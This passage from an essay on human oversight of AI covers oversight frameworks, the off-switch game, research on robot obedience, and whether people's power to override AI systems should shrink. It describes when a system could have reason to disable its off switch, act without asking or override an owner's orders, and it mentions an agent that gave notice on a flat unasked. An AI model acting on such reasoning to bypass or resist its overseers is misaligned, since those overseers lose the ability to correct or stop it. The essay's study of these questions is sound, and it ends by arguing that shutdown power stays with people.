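2. She has to be able to detect what matters in it. One odd rejection is hard to notice among 300.
3. She has to interpret it correctly. A two-year gap in someone's career might mean that he was unreliable or that he was nursing a parent.
4. She has to be capable of acting, which takes authority, skill and willingness. A recruiter whose bonus depends on speed may have the first two and still let everything through.
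5. The intervention has to be feasible. If the program sends its rejection letters immediately, she can only apologise.

She needs all five to correct a mistake. If each were in place for 90% of the program's mistakes, independently of the others, she could correct only about 59% of them. The bail judges had the information and the authority, but most still failed at the third step.

When oversight fails in this way, it may leave people worse off than having no oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that it can create an illusion of control, and that the overseer may be blamed for failures she had no real chance to prevent. When they applied their framework to hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. A second overseer is therefore useful only if someone has decided what each of them must do.

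A recruiter who sees applications one at a time can't tell that a hiring program rejects too many women over fifty, but someone who reviews a month's decisions together could. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe three layers of oversight. People in the first layer correct single outputs as they appear. People in the second monitor the system's performance over time and can have it redesigned or retrained, and people in the third enforce the law and contracts. In the paper's medical example, a radiologist overrides one reading, while a governance committee can restrict the program to certain groups of patients.

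Dividing the power to override an AI system between the radiologist and a committee is better than giving all of it to the person using the system. The radiologist knows things about a patient that the committee doesn't, such as an old injury, and the committee can count errors that she would put down to bad luck. A hospital that appoints only one of them loses the protection the other provides, because neither can do the other's job.

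### The off-switch game

The framework assumes that the system will let people intervene. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system that is trying to benefit a person would have a reason to allow this. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, such a system might resist being switched off because it can't complete a task, such as fetching coffee, once it is off.

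In the game, a robot has thought of an action but isn't sure whether it would be good for the person. It has three options:

1. It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
2. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.
3. It can switch itself off.

Disabling the off switch is one way to take the first option. An agent can also take it by acting without asking, as the agent that gave notice on the father's flat did.

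Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot first asks someone who always judges correctly, he will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so asking is worth 8 on average.

Now suppose he judges both good and bad actions correctly with probability *q*. He allows a good action with probability *q*, which adds 8*q*, and mistakenly allows a bad one with probability 1 − *q*, which subtracts 4(1 − *q*). Asking is therefore worth 12*q* − 4, which is more than 4 only if *q* is greater than two thirds.

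| How often the person judges correctly | Value of asking him | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 67% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 4 |
| 100% | 8 | 4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot trying to benefit a person who never makes mistakes loses nothing by waiting for that person's decision, even if it is very confident in its plan. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, it gains by waiting because it learns which from the person's decision.

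A robot that is certain what an action is worth has nothing to learn from its human overseer. Waiting for the overseer's decision is then as good as the robot's best alternative only if the overseer never errs. So a robot that is certain and doubts its overseer's judgment has a reason to bypass the overseer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently from the fixed *q* above. Their person errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

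Δ = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

where *r* is how sharply the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, on average, and *c* is the chance that he overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from asking when it is very unsure and the person responds to what is actually good. It loses when it has a strong and well-founded expectation and he often overrules it.

A rubber-stamp overseer, who allows 95% of good actions and 95% of bad ones, has an *r* of zero. With the numbers above, asking him is worth 95% of 4, or 3.8, slightly less than not asking. But he makes the right decision 77% of the time, because most of the actions are good. An employer who measured only how often overseers were right would think this one was doing quite well.

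Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. An assistant that asked its owner to confirm every email would be easy to correct, but the owner would soon stop using it.

A follow-up, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), lets the person signal what he wants before the robot decides. It again finds that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what he wants. But even an uncertain robot might act alone if its overseer's judgment is bad enough.

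The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from their use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Their argument depends on the robot trying to benefit the person. If training has left a system certain of a slightly different goal, the argument gives it no reason to wait for the person's decision.

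### What obedience costs

A system that always obeys a person will make his mistakes too. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measured what people give up by insisting on obedience. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action. He knows what he wants, but he doesn't always give the order that would get it. The robot learns his preferences from his orders and can then follow an order or do something else.

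"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the person, which makes the best use of what it has learned, never does worse on average than one that simply obeys. It does better unless the person always gives the best order. In the long run, it helps people who give the worst orders most, though it learns more slowly from them because their orders are less informative. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right.

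A serious argument against permanent obedience is that some people shouldn't be able to override the system. In one example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly imagine a car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard, and they think it shouldn't give the toddler a way to switch it off.

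But the proof depends on the robot having the right model, and Milli and colleagues show what happens when it doesn't. Suppose a travel program can represent preferences about price and journey time, but not a fear of flying. Its owner orders a twelve-hour train journey when a flight is cheaper and takes two hours. No preference for saving time or money would make the train the better choice, so the program treats her order as a mistake and books the flight.

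In simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more, and still eventually did as well as possible. Designers who aren't sure whether people care about something should therefore include it in the model.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of what it calculates, but for each one it works out what it would have done if that order were all it knew about the person. A robot that learns in the way they recommend should nearly always choose the ordered action, because some set of preferences usually explains a single order. If it often chooses differently, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey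 from then on. This improved results when the model was incomplete and didn't worsen them otherwise.

The test can't catch every gap. If the owner's first ten trips had all been short and the train had also been cheapest each time, the travel program's choices would have matched every order, and it would have passed the test even though it had no information about her fear of flying.

A system may also overestimate its own reliability. In the off-switch game, suppose it estimates that 95% of its actions are good, and its overseer judges correctly 85% of the time. By its figures, it should act without asking, because acting at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth about 7.9. But if only 80% of its actions are good, acting at once is worth 4 and asking is worth 6.2. Asking therefore loses about 0.6 if the estimate is right and gains 2.2 if the true figure is 80%. This makes asking the better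 choice if there is more than about a one in five chance that the true figure is 80%, and the system can't work out that chance from its own estimate.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience. This advice seems only partly right to me, and the hard part is deciding what would count as the end of "now".

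 That depends on whether people should lose some of their power to override as systems become more reliable.

### Whether the power to override should shrink

The case for shrinking the authority to override an AI system is mostly arithmetic. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20, the more often the system's actions are good, the better its overseer has to be to be worth consulting.

| How often the system's actions are good | Value of acting at once | How often the person must judge correctly for asking to be better |
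|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 90.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 98.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 99.8% |

Schneier on Security's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025) describes how computers overtook people at chess. For a while, a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, but now the best computer wins on its own. The essay predicts that the same will eventually happen with other factual tasks, such as deciding whether a tumour is cancerous. If it does, a doctor who keeps overriding the program's readings will harm her patients.

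However, the table sets the harm from a bad action at 20. Suppose instead that the harm is 2,000 and the system's actions are good 99% of the time. Acting at once then has an expected value of about −10, so the system shouldn't act alone. If it first asks a person who judges correctly 90% of the time, the expected value is about 7. An overseer who is less reliable than the system can therefore be well worth having when mistakes are terrible, which is a reason to tie the overseer's power to the stakes as well as to the system's record.

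A program's track record may mislead, because a program that is right about 99% of scans in the hospitals that tested it can do much worse in a hospital with a different scanner. This is one of the situations in which Lange thinks doctors should not defer to the program. A faulty program can also harm more patients than a surgeon with a bad habit, because it can repeat the fault in every hospital that uses it before anyone compares results.

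It would also be hard to give the power back. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI systems can erode the expertise people need to oversee them. If radiologists stop reading scans for ten years because the program reads them better, a hospital that then finds a fault in the program may have nobody who can take over. Keeping that skill costs money, since doctors have to practise on scans the program could have read.

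Accuracy doesn't settle questions of value either. Schneier on Security would leave those to people, because questions such as what immigration policy a country should have depend on what its people value. Colin, a commenter on the essay, doubts that questions of value can be separated so clearly from others. Self-driving cars might one day kill fewer people than human drivers do, and a society could still find those deaths less acceptable. Another commenter objects that people's moral answers vary with the weather and with whether they have had lunch. That may be true of how people decide, but knowing best still doesn't give anyone the authority to decide for others.

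These arguments apply to some powers more than others. If evidence shows that a program reads scans better than radiologists, including in cases where they disagree with it, that is a good reason to stop them from changing its readings on a hunch. They could still report information the program lacks, such as an old injury. The same evidence does not justify taking away a patient's right to refuse an operation the program recommends, because that right does not depend on medical skill.

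The power to shut down an AI system should be the last override that people give up. Correcting individual outputs does harm whenever the overseer is wrong, which may be every day. If a hospital shuts its system down once in three years, its work slows for a few days, and being able to do so protects patients against faults that nobody foresaw. The hospital needs trained staff and an agreed way to treat patients while the system is off.

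Whoever decides to narrow these powers should be independent of the company that sells the system, because the company would save money on support and complaints if fewer people could interfere. The system shouldn't decide either. Ms B's doctors disagreed with her choice and ended up questioning her ability to make it, and a system that could declare its overseers incompetent might do the same whenever they tried to stop it. A parent or manufacturer can decide before a journey that a toddler shouldn't have the switch, but the car shouldn't be able to decide during the journey that an adult passenger isn't competent to use it.
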